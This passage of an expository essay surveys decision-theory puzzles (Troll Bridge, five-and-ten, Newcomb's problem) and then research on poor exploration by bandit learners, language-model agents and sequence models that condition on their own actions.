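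Fallenstein explains this using models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are one such model. Other models also contain infinitely large "numbers", and because logicians encode proofs as numbers, these models can contain "proofs" that nobody could write down. PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model. So when the agent works out what follows from action 1, it is in effect looking at all the models in which it takes action 1.

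The chicken rule guarantees that PA has models in which the agent takes action 1, but these models are nonstandard. In the standard model, the agent takes action 2. It takes action 1 only in models that contain a "proof" that it won't, because the rule then makes it do the opposite. Those are exactly the models in which action 1 leads to the worst outcome. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome, although an agent that really took action 1 would get the best. The same happens in Troll Bridge, where the agent crosses only in models in which PA "proves" a contradiction.

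The agent's logic gives it no sign that anything is wrong. PA assigns exactly one outcome to each action, and the agent correctly picks the better of the two. In some other problems, PA can't settle what an action leads to, so we wouldn't expect an agent that relies on PA to do well. Fallenstein's proof covers only agents that use PA, but a designer could set a matching problem for an agent with a stronger system.

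### An agent that could take the risk

The case against the reasoning is stronger for an agent that weighs probabilities, because such an agent could judge that the bridge is probably safe without proving it.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent chooses by conditional expectation and stays if there is a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. If its logic is consistent, it never uses the chicken rule, and the bridge is safe.

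Let C again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", and suppose the agent's logic proves C. The agent then gives probability 0 to crossing and receiving anything other than −10. If it gives crossing any probability, its expected payoff conditional on crossing is −10, which is worse than the 0 for staying. So it would cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the logic proves C, C is true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves C, and the agent stays.

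The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the agent loses only 0.000001 in the explosion instead of 10. An agent that weighed the risk would then cross even if it gave the bridge only a one-in-a-million chance of holding, because a one-in-a-million chance of 10 is worth 0.00001, ten times the possible loss. The agent in the proof still refuses, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion, and even a tiny loss is worse than the 0 it gets by not crossing.

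This agent passes all four tests. It values crossing at −10 because of a conclusion about why it would cross, although crossing would actually yield 10. It then stays, which makes C vacuously true. No initial probabilities that respect logic would help, because C is a theorem.

Changing the tie rule doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent crossed when there was a tie, the troll could also blow up the bridge after ties, and the proof would work as before.

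### Respect for proofs

An agent that gives probability 0 to everything its logic refutes is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of its beliefs. No real agent is logically omniscient, but Demski says the argument needs only the weaker assumptions that the agent becomes certain of the conclusion of any proof it has seen and that it eventually sees the proof of C.

Several readers thought uncertainty about logic should protect the agent. One pointed out that an uncertain agent doesn't need a proof to cross, because a 99% chance of receiving 10 is enough. Demski replied that the agent may well begin with such an estimate, but will abandon it once it sees a valid proof of C.

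A reader asked what "provable" means here. If it means provable in PA, the agent might not have found the proof yet and could cross because its estimate was still high. The bridge would hold, so a proof of C wouldn't make C true. If it means that the agent's limited search can find the proof, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version, but acknowledged that a limited search isn't guaranteed to find the right proof without further assumptions. This agent, like the bounded five-and-ten agent, is sure to go wrong only if its search is long enough.

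According to a reply under *Musings on Exploration*, Löb's theorem fails if "P is provable" is replaced by "P has a probability of at least 0.95". The Troll Bridge argument might therefore not apply to an agent that became very confident, rather than certain, of what it had proved.

### Exploring agents and logical inductors

Exploration doesn't avoid the problem, though it might seem that an agent that sometimes crosses at random would find out whether the bridge is safe. Demski treats exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule, since an agent that crosses at random is also crossing for some reason other than that it's a good idea. The troll therefore punishes exploration too.

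In the version for an exploring agent, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing in a certain round yields −10. It then expects less from crossing than from staying, so if it crosses, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule. The bridge explodes in both cases, and Löb's theorem applies again. Experience can't correct the agent, because it now crosses only in rounds when the troll blows up the bridge.

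*Troll Bridge* also claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 on each ordinary crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the proof and stops crossing. The post does not prove this claim, saying that the proof is more complicated than the others.

Demski had sketched the argument for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017). This agent runs its market for a short time, uses the early prices to choose a policy, and lets the policy use later prices to choose an action. Staying yields 5, and crossing yields 10, or 0 if the agent is exploring. Suppose the market has a proof that crossing yields 0 by the time the agent chooses its policy in round n. If n is large enough, the early prices reflect the proof, and the agent chooses a policy of staying. It then crosses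 only when exploring, so the proved claim is true. Shortening the early run doesn't help if its length keeps growing from round to round, because the market eventually has time to find the proof.

Demski said he hadn't checked this sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that it worked. He suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the money and wants the agent to cross. Demski thought such a trader would lose all its money as soon as the market started proving that crossing was bad, at least if the price of anything proved jumps to 100%.

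*Passing Troll Bridge*, a follow-up from February 2018, examines Christiano's question more closely and concludes that the agent probably does stop crossing if prices jump to 100% once a statement is proved. Ordinary logical inductors also appear to be at risk, because of a loophole in how they limit bets. A trader may bet only what it can afford to lose, but a bet on a proved statement can't lose. A small trader can therefore wait for a proof and then buy as many contracts as it can specify, overwhelming the rich trader. This makes the market believe what it has proved, which is the step the Löbian argument needs.

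The loophole also weakens the example in which a rich trader keeps Garrabrant's agent taking the $5. Once the market has a proof that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader can outbid the rich one. The post says this invalidates the supposed proof that different logical inductors settle on different bills. But its author strongly suspects that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either bill. The loophole might also let the original spurious proofs into the market.

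The post then proposes a modified market that limits how many contracts a trader can buy, even when the bet can't lose. An agent using this market seems to keep crossing. In the post's version of the problem, crossing pays 1, staying pays 0.5 and an explosion pays 0. A rich trader buys contracts on a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and will spend everything it has, if needed, before the price drops under 50.5 cents. The agent therefore expects slightly more from crossing than from staying, and crosses. Other traders can push the price down only by selling, for about 51 cents, contracts that nearly always pay a dollar, so they tend to lose money.

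With this limit, a proof that the bridge will explode might not change the agent's decision. The proof would then not make its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem no longer implies that the proof exists. The result depends on the market receiving unbiased reports of good and bad crossings, and on a conjecture that a gambler playing a losing game rarely catches up with a much richer opponent. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, although according to the post, every theorem in the original logical induction paper still holds for it. The post calls the design "horribly hacky".

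In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds this kind of solution interesting but unprincipled. The market does well because it gives its own proofs less weight than it could. Giving them more weight would improve its beliefs, since traders could no longer collect free money, but would make its decision much worse.

### Insane or merely cautious

People disagree about whether the agent's reasoning is faulty. In a comment on *Troll Bridge*, Gurkenglas gave a version of it that sounds quite sensible. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge would explode and it had better not cross.

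Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. She expects to bungle it if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. Demski thinks she should work out what the move leads to before treating it as a sign that she plays badly.

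After some discussion, he conceded part of the point. A player who makes a bad-looking move may reasonably expect to make more bad moves if she had a separate reason to think the first was bad. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad because of the mistakes she expects to follow it. The proof-search agent may have a separate reason, because it can never prove that crossing is safe, so if it did cross, something would have gone wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk, so its refusal is much harder to defend.

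People also disagree about whether the agent may reason as if it controlled PA's consistency. Demski thinks this is the main question in deciding whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based agents. Some defenders of these agents see nothing wrong with such reasoning. One commenter argued that the agent is correct about what kind of agent it is, since any agent with its code that crossed would have to be inconsistent. Another replied that an onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent is deciding what to do and should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed with this reply.

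Demski compares the agent's situation to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem in decision theory. In that problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is a sign of having the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would lead the agent to cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he has never been satisfied with how the original is set up.

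*Musings on Exploration* argues that the exploring version is unfair. Trying actions at random is one of the main ways to learn what causes what, and the troll punishes it. A designer could adapt the troll to most methods of exploration, including those that don't use randomness. Even a person might learn to avoid a bridge that exploded whenever she thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens." This argument is a good reason not to expect every learner to cross, but it doesn't explain why an agent that has crossed safely many times should stop because of a proof. It also doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which can cross without exploring.

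One reader proposed that the agent could avoid trouble by not thinking too much about the crossing. It would reason that it is usually sensible, decide to cross, and stop there. Demski objected that the agent would need some way to know when to stop. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. The reader then suggested letting the agent return to an earlier state of belief after a harmful thought. Demski thought that the decision to go back could reveal what the agent was trying to forget.

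Demski doesn't expect trolls of this kind to be a common danger. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. Designers need something like the chicken rule to prevent spurious proofs, which he considers much more common than such trolls, but the rule makes a different Löbian proof possible. He says Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it.

### Counterfactuals that agree with conditional expectations

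By 2021, Demski thought there was a way to avoid this problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he distinguishes an agent's conditional expectation for an action from its counterfactual expectation, which is what it thinks it would get by taking the action. Evidential decision theory treats the two as the same. Demski proposes that they should be equal in practice, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

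An agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should be equal because a bookmaker could otherwise take its money. Suppose an agent's conditional expectation for taking the $10 is $10, but its counterfactual expectation is $6. A bookmaker offers it a $9 contract that pays whatever the agent gets from taking the bill, with a refund if the agent leaves the bill. The agent buys the contract because it expects to get $10 if it takes the bill. When it is about to take the bill, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $7. The agent now thinks the contract would pay only $6, so it sells and loses $2. If it had left the bill, it would have broken even. A set of bets that can lose someone money but never earn them any is a form of Dutch book, and Demski argues that a bookmaker can make one against any agent whose two expectations differ.

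This seems to favour evidential decision theory, which fails Troll Bridge, but the failure depends on what the agent would do if it had proved that crossing pays −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing would then have to be −10. If its counterfactual expectation is allowed to differ, that expectation can remain at 10, and the agent would cross because it thought crossing was a good idea. The troll would do nothing and the agent would receive 10. A proof that crossing pays −10 would therefore no longer make this true, so Löb's theorem doesn't supply the proof. Without the proof, nothing forces the conditional expectation down to −10, so both expectations can be 10 and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

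The two expectations differ only in a situation that never arises. A troll could be designed to blow up the bridge if they would differ in that situation, but Demski thinks this would make the problem pointless. The troll would punish every agent that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and agents that do follow it don't cross, so it would be obvious that nobody should cross.

A reader worried that the agent would have to trust an estimate that its own logic had refuted. Demski accepted that solving the problem requires this. He wants agents to learn their counterfactual expectations from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges, rather than deduce them. The reader's case is also hypothetical, because an agent that works as Demski describes never sees the proof.

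He didn't have a method for making the two expectations agree. The loosest rule he considers only requires a counterfactual expectation to be correct for the action the agent takes. Eisenstat favoured a theory of this kind for some time, but later accepted the betting argument against it. Demski also suspects that agents using it would learn badly, and illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. A small box contains $1, and a big box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big box. An agent that believes its choice can't affect the contents normally takes both boxes, but it may sometimes take only the big box to see what happens. It then receives $10 and concludes that taking both would have paid $11 in that round, when in fact it would have paid $1. The agent can't replay the round and take both boxes, so nothing corrects this belief, and any trader that bet on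 the correct figure probably loses its money.

Cancelling bets on actions that the agent doesn't take would protect that trader. But the conditional bets in Garrabrant's market are built from ordinary contracts, so a proof that crossing yields −10 fixes their prices and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski would like conditional bets to be basic instead, so that such a proof doesn't automatically change their prices. This means giving up the usual ratio formula for conditional probability, even when the condition has nonzero probability. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because these bets favoured crossing, and that possibility is enough to block the proof.

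Demski said that he hadn't constructed such bets or any other complete version of the proposal. He left open which further rules counterfactual expectations should obey, what an agent using them would learn, how it would do in other decision problems, and whether it would keep its design if it could rewrite itself, a property called tiling. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to tiling and sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected payoff, but they study several versions of updateless decision theory, not the separate counterfactual expectations that Demski proposed for Troll Bridge.

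## Reinforcement learners and language-model agents that never try the better option

Most reinforcement learners don't reason about themselves. A simple one estimates the reward for each action and corrects an estimate only when it takes that action and sees the reward. It can still take the $5 forever, because it never corrects a wrong estimate for the $10 if it doesn't take it.

### A learner that sticks with the $5

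A greedy learner always takes the bill with the higher estimated value. Suppose its estimates start at 0 for the $5 and −1 for the $10. After each round, it sets its estimate for the bill it took to that bill's average payoff so far.

| Round | Estimate for the $5 | Estimate for the $10 | Bill taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | $5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | $5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | −1 | $5 | 5 |

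After one round, the learner's estimate for the $5 is exactly right, but its estimate for the $10 stays at −1 however long it plays.

A high starting estimate prevents this. If both estimates start at 20 and the learner takes the $5 first, its estimate for the $5 falls to 5. The $10 now looks better, so the learner tries it, finds it pays 10, and takes it from then on.

Let e₅ and e₁₀ be the starting estimates, and suppose that the learner takes the $10 when there is a tie. Then

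$$\text{the learner always takes the \$5} \iff e_{10} < 5 \ \text{ and } \ e_{10} < e_5.$$

This is the condition Benson-Tilsen found for his proof-search agent, with starting estimates in place of the first payoffs the agent tests. His agent gives the $10 a low value because it has proved that it won't take the $10, whereas the learner has no data.

Exploration also solves the problem. Suppose the learner ignores its estimates in 10% of rounds and flips a fair coin to choose a bill. It then tries the $10 this way once in 20 rounds on average, and one try is enough to correct the estimate. The chance that it still hasn't tried the $10 after 100 rounds is about 0.6%. Once it prefers the $10, it still takes the $5 once in 20 rounds on average because of the coin flips, which costs it an average of 25 cents a round.

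The greedy learner undervalues the $10 and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. But it resembles the diner with the unfair review more than the singer, because its low estimate doesn't depend on predicting its own choices, so it fails the self-reference test. It also fails the inevitability test, since other starting estimates would have led it to the $10.

### When greedy learning fails

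If rewards vary, a greedy learner can get stuck even after trying everything. Suppose one option pays $1 in 60% of rounds and another pays $1 in 50%, and the learner tries each once before becoming greedy. There is a 20% chance that the better option pays nothing on its first try and the worse one pays $1. The better option's average is then 0, and the worse option's average can fall but never reach 0, so the learner never goes back to the better option. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) proves that, with more options, the learner never returns to those that pay nothing on their first try if any other option pays on its first try.

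Researchers call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem. The learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that whether greedy learning fails in such problems depends on whether a decoy exists. A decoy is a false account of the rewards that gives the correct value for one option but wrongly makes that option the best.

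In the five-and-ten problem, "the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0" is a decoy. A learner that accepts it takes the $5 and receives 5 as expected, so it has no reason to doubt that the $10 pays 0. The original proof-search agent proves a sentence with the same content.

Slivkins and his co-authors prove that a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of getting stuck forever if its background knowledge allows a decoy. If there is no decoy, its total losses grow very slowly. Background knowledge can rule out decoys. For example, a learner that knows the two bills add up to $15 can work out the value of the $10 by taking the $5.

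The chance of getting stuck may be very small, so the theorem doesn't imply that greedy learners usually fail. But greedy learning succeeds only when there is no decoy, and such problems are easy because almost any sensible method solves them. The results extend to reinforcement learning with a series of decisions in each episode. Varied circumstances sometimes help greedy learners. For example, a recommendation system whose customers differ enough may try many products without ever exploring on purpose.

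Learners that explore a little can still give up on the better option. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of users who each make a few choices and pass their results on. Each user explores only as far as it helps with their own choices. For any fixed number of choices per user, there is some chance that the group gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries.

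### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists call a stable situation that rests on untested beliefs a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs only have to agree with what the player observes. A Nash equilibrium requires the beliefs to be correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits the idea of self-confirming equilibrium to Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993.

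Suppose a shopkeeper never lowers her prices because she wrongly thinks her rival would start a price war. Since she never lowers them, everything she sees is consistent with her belief. Players can hold wrong beliefs of this kind in a self-confirming equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, and the less the players can observe, the more self-confirming equilibria there are.

The greedy learner is in a one-player version of this situation. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) shows that a self-confirming equilibrium is a resting point for learning, meaning that players who reach one have no reason to change what they do.

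*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) reports that Fudenberg and Levine also showed that patient, long-lived players experiment enough to discover whether another choice would be better. Patience matters because the player can use the information many times. Suppose the learner with an estimate of −1 for the $10 has 1,000 rounds left and assigns a 1% chance to the bill paying $10. Trying it costs about $6 if the estimate is right. If the estimate is wrong, the learner gains $5 in each of the remaining 999 rounds, and a 1% chance of that gain is worth about $50.

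Demski favours this kind of exploration in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, because an agent that weighs the value of information against the risk can avoid disastrous actions. However, this only works if the agent is uncertain, since a learner that is certain taking the $10 yields −1 expects to gain nothing from checking.

### When rewards depend on the learner's habits

So far, the reward for taking a bill has not depended on what the learner usually does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards also depend on their policy, the probability with which they take each action.

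The main illustration is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and look better overall. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, so its journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment missed this because it measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

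They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which a small box contains 5 and a predictor puts 10 in a big box with probability p, where p is the learner's own probability of taking only the big box. On average, taking only the big box yields 10p and taking both yields 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5 in any single round, whatever the learner's policy. But the policy yields an average of 5 + 5p, which is highest when the learner always takes only the big box.

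Bell and his co-authors consider value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action, like the learner in the example with the bills. If such a learner keeps exploring and becomes greedy over time, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to take both boxes. A learner that settles on it gets 5 a round when it could have had 10.

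The trouble comes from exploration. A learner that usually takes only the big box receives 10, but when it explores by taking both boxes, it usually receives 15, which encourages it to switch. If it keeps taking both, the predictor stops filling the big box. The learner then receives 5 for taking both and nothing on the rare occasions when it takes only the big box. Its estimates for both actions are now accurate, so it has no reason to change. A learner that never explored could have gone on taking only the big box.

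This failure resembles the one in Garrabrant's example, where an agent misses a large reward for being predictable. The learner's low estimate for taking only the big box is correct for a single round, but it undervalues the habit of taking only the big box, for which it keeps no estimate. It also doesn't predict its own behaviour, because the predictor does that.

Some learners never settle on any policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the man will choose. Escaping is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The man does best by flipping a fair coin. A learner that is greedy except for occasional exploration never chooses the two cities with equal probability. Once it favours one city, Death tends to go there, and the other city starts to look better.

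Softmax learners, which choose an action more often the higher its estimated value, can mix their actions more smoothly. In simulations of a similar problem, they reliably found the best mixture if they became greedy slowly enough. But Bell's team also built a three-action problem in which these learners can't settle either. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to mix the actions evenly, and learning pushes a learner that is near this policy further away.

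### Demski's reason for excluding reinforcement learners

Demski doesn't count a reinforcement learner's refusal to cross as a real case of Troll Bridge, because either the refusal depends on the learner's starting estimate, or the troll stops every learner, which makes the problem unfair. In *Troll Bridge*, he compares avoiding the harsher troll to keeping your hand out of a fire that burns you every time. He concludes that the problem is mainly about agents that reason logically.

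Starting estimates matter in the plain five-and-ten problem too, since the greedy learner takes the $5 only because it started with a low estimate for the $10. But this problem isn't unfair, because no troll punishes the learner for taking the $10, so the learner's mistake is real. Exploration easily corrects it by showing what the $10 is worth, whereas in Troll Bridge exploration makes crossing look dangerous.

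Still, dependence on a starting estimate may not be enough to exclude the learner. A designer chooses the starting estimates, and a greedy learner that starts with 0 for the $5 and −1 for the $10 will always take the $5. Benson-Tilsen's agent also takes the $5 with some search orders and the $10 with others. If the search order is part of that agent's design, the starting estimates could be part of the learner's design too.

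Newcomb's problem also doesn't fit Demski's argument neatly, because a learner's trouble with it doesn't have to come from an unlucky start or an impossible task. No starting estimate lets an exploring learner of the kind Bell's team describes settle on taking only the big box. But the problem isn't unfair, since any agent that keeps taking only the big box gets 10 a round.

Self-reference is a clearer reason to separate these learners from the proof-search agents. The greedy learner had its value of −1 before it chose anything, and that value does not depend on what it expects to choose.

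### Early experiments on language models

A language model can act as a learner without further training when the prompt describes the options, lists its earlier choices and rewards, and asks it to choose again. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In their main test, the model chose among five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time.

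With a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds each. In shorter runs of 100 rounds, GPT-4 never pressed the best button during the second half in 50% of runs, compared with 48% for a greedy algorithm and 2% for an algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB adds a bonus to the average reward of options it has rarely tried, which works much like a high starting estimate.

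With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, so it wasn't simply greedy. Some other prompts made it press all the buttons about equally often, so it failed to use what it had learned.

Only GPT-4 worked well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, summarized each button's average reward, and had it reason step by step before choosing. In a longer test with 40 runs of 200 rounds, it never chose the best button in the last 100 rounds in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% when it was given the raw record instead of the summary.

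To look more closely at why models fail, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used sets of 64 bandit problems, each lasting 50 rounds. When the models reasoned step by step on problems with 10 options, the smallest tried 40% of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without that reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new options after the first 10 rounds.

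The team also asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the highest-scoring option 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that option in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried. Schmied and his co-authors call this a "knowing-doing gap".

Gemma worked out which option it should try and then chose another, so its written calculation did not undervalue the better option. This is quite different from the five-and-ten problem, where an agent with a spurious proof acts sensibly on a wrong value for the $10.

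When the largest model had to try every option once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently choose well once it had seen a reward from each option. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems also increased the share of options the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for trying new options during this training raised the share from 50% to 70%.

### Newer models

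Newer models still have some of these difficulties. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other models, whose success rates were 60% and 50%. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one.

Picking the worse partner is weak evidence of poor judgement in this test, because even someone who gave each partner 25 questions would see the worse one score higher about one time in five. The models rarely checked again, which is stronger evidence. UCB had the same number of rounds and usually moved towards the better partner.

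*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces search tasks with traps. In one, a language model explores a tree whose branches contain hidden rewards. Some branches give high rewards at first but then hardly improve, while others start low and lead to the best rewards. With 36 steps, GPT-5 found a reward worth 58% of the maximum on average, compared with 94% for a simple method that chose branches partly at random. GPT-5 came closer to the simple methods on two other tasks, scoring about 90% as high.

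Dividing the same number of steps among several independent attempts improved the models' results. The researchers prove that, on these tasks, this can't help a model that already searches as well as possible. It helped these models because a fresh attempt isn't committed to the branch that an earlier attempt chose.

The closest match to the greedy learner's bad starting estimate is in *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026). The researchers gave models three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and changed only the options' names. In the misleading version, "Highest" had the lowest reward and "Lowest" had the highest. They also used descriptive names that led the model to predict that the wrong option would do well. The table shows results for a clothing recommendation task. A score of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

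| Chooser | Meaningless names | Misleading ranks | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | does not read names | does not read names |

With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option essentially every time. The rewards didn't vary, so trying each option once would have revealed the best one. Gemini did as well as UCB when the names were meaningless and was much harder to mislead, though descriptive names still hurt its performance. Each language model's result comes from only 10 runs, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

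The models explored far more when the rewards were negative, as a greedy learner would if its initial estimates were all 0. Such a learner would stick with an option that first gave it a reward of 25, but after a first reward of −75 it would switch, because every untried option would look better. Telling the models that the names might mislead them helped a little, and adding an instruction to explore helped much more.

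Language models can also explore poorly even when their written reasoning includes an intention to explore. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but they mostly chose experiments similar to ones already in the prompt. On two of three measures, a stronger stated intention to explore wasn't associated with more exploration.

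Akke's team doesn't consider this a knowing-doing gap, because the models did try to act on their intentions but were poor at finding experiments that would teach them something new. Removing the record of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration. The team also found that the models reacted too strongly to new results, whereas Austin's models seemed to keep relying on what the names suggested. These findings are compatible, because in the test with misleading names even the worst option gave a positive reward, so choosing it produced nothing that clearly contradicted the model's expectation.

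None of these experiments shows a model rejecting an option because it predicts that it won't choose that option. The misleading names come closest to the five-and-ten problem, but they work like the greedy learner's −1 and don't involve self-reference.

Past choices can also influence a model more directly. Schmied's team gave Gemma 2 models records in which one action appeared repeatedly. The smallest model chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. The team suspects that this habit comes from training models to imitate text. A model with the habit could keep taking the $5 because it had taken it before, even if its record showed that the $10 paid more.

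## Sequence models that expect themselves to act badly

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in recorded sequences, such as the next word in a text or the next move in a chess game. A designer can turn the model into a policy by having it predict a player's next move and then making that move. The move and what happens next go into the record, and the model predicts again. Decision Transformers, a common design of this kind, also put the desired result at the start of the record, so that the model predicts what a player who went on to win would do.

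During training, every action in the record came from someone else, who often knew things that weren't in the record. Each action was therefore evidence about the situation and about the player. Once the model acts for itself, its own actions enter the record in the same form, and it may treat them as the same kind of evidence. It can then be wrong about the world or about how well it will play later. If it wrongly expects to play badly, it may turn down the better option, much as an agent with a spurious proof does.

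### Treating a guess as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the first kind of error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these recordings, the opened box always contains the prize, whether it is box 1 or box 2.

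When the model has to choose, it has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random. After picking box 1, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, though the real chance is one half. It would have made the same prediction after picking box 2. Ortega and his co-authors call this a self-delusion.

The error comes from conditioning on the action, which means updating every belief as if somebody else had taken it. The model should instead intervene on the action, written do(action). This means treating the action as set from outside, so that it affects what comes later but reveals nothing about what came before:

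$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{open box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do(open box 1)}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the expert, the location of the prize determined the action. Intervening cuts that link, which is also the usual remedy in Bayesian networks.

The delusion does more damage when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating this expert without knowing which machine is best should learn from the payouts. But if it conditions on its own actions, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If machine 3 then pays nothing, those odds are divided by only 3, so they end up twice as high as before the play.

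When the model conditioned on its actions, it settled on the wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. In one of these runs, it played the same machine 19 times and won only 5 times. In three other runs, it intervened on its actions and was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

The model that conditions on its own choices partly meets the four tests. It treats those choices as evidence about the machines, and overrating one machine makes it underrate the best one. Losses don't correct this, because the model takes each play as stronger evidence for a machine than the loss that follows is against it. But the model found the best machine in one run, so the failure isn't inevitable and depends on its early random choices.

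Language models also add their own words to the record. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu. The guess then looks like a statement by someone who has seen the menu, and the assistant may repeat it even after a customer corrects it. Conditioning and intervening differ little when the rest of the record already shows what the expert knew.

One remedy is to have an expert watch the model play and say at each step what the expert would have done. Training then rewards the model for giving that action a high probability, whatever action the model took. Recordings can't replace the expert, even if they include every possible sequence. Once the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what the expert would do next. Another recording may match the model's choices but come from a game with a different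 hidden situation.

### Expecting poor play later

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure an auto-suggestive delusion. Its example is a model that copies a successful stock trader without seeing the trader's private information. Every recorded trade made a profit, so the model expects a profit whether it buys or sells. The paper also describes a new failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model is wrong about its own later actions.

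Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Every other sequence loses, so the best plan is to choose three diamonds.

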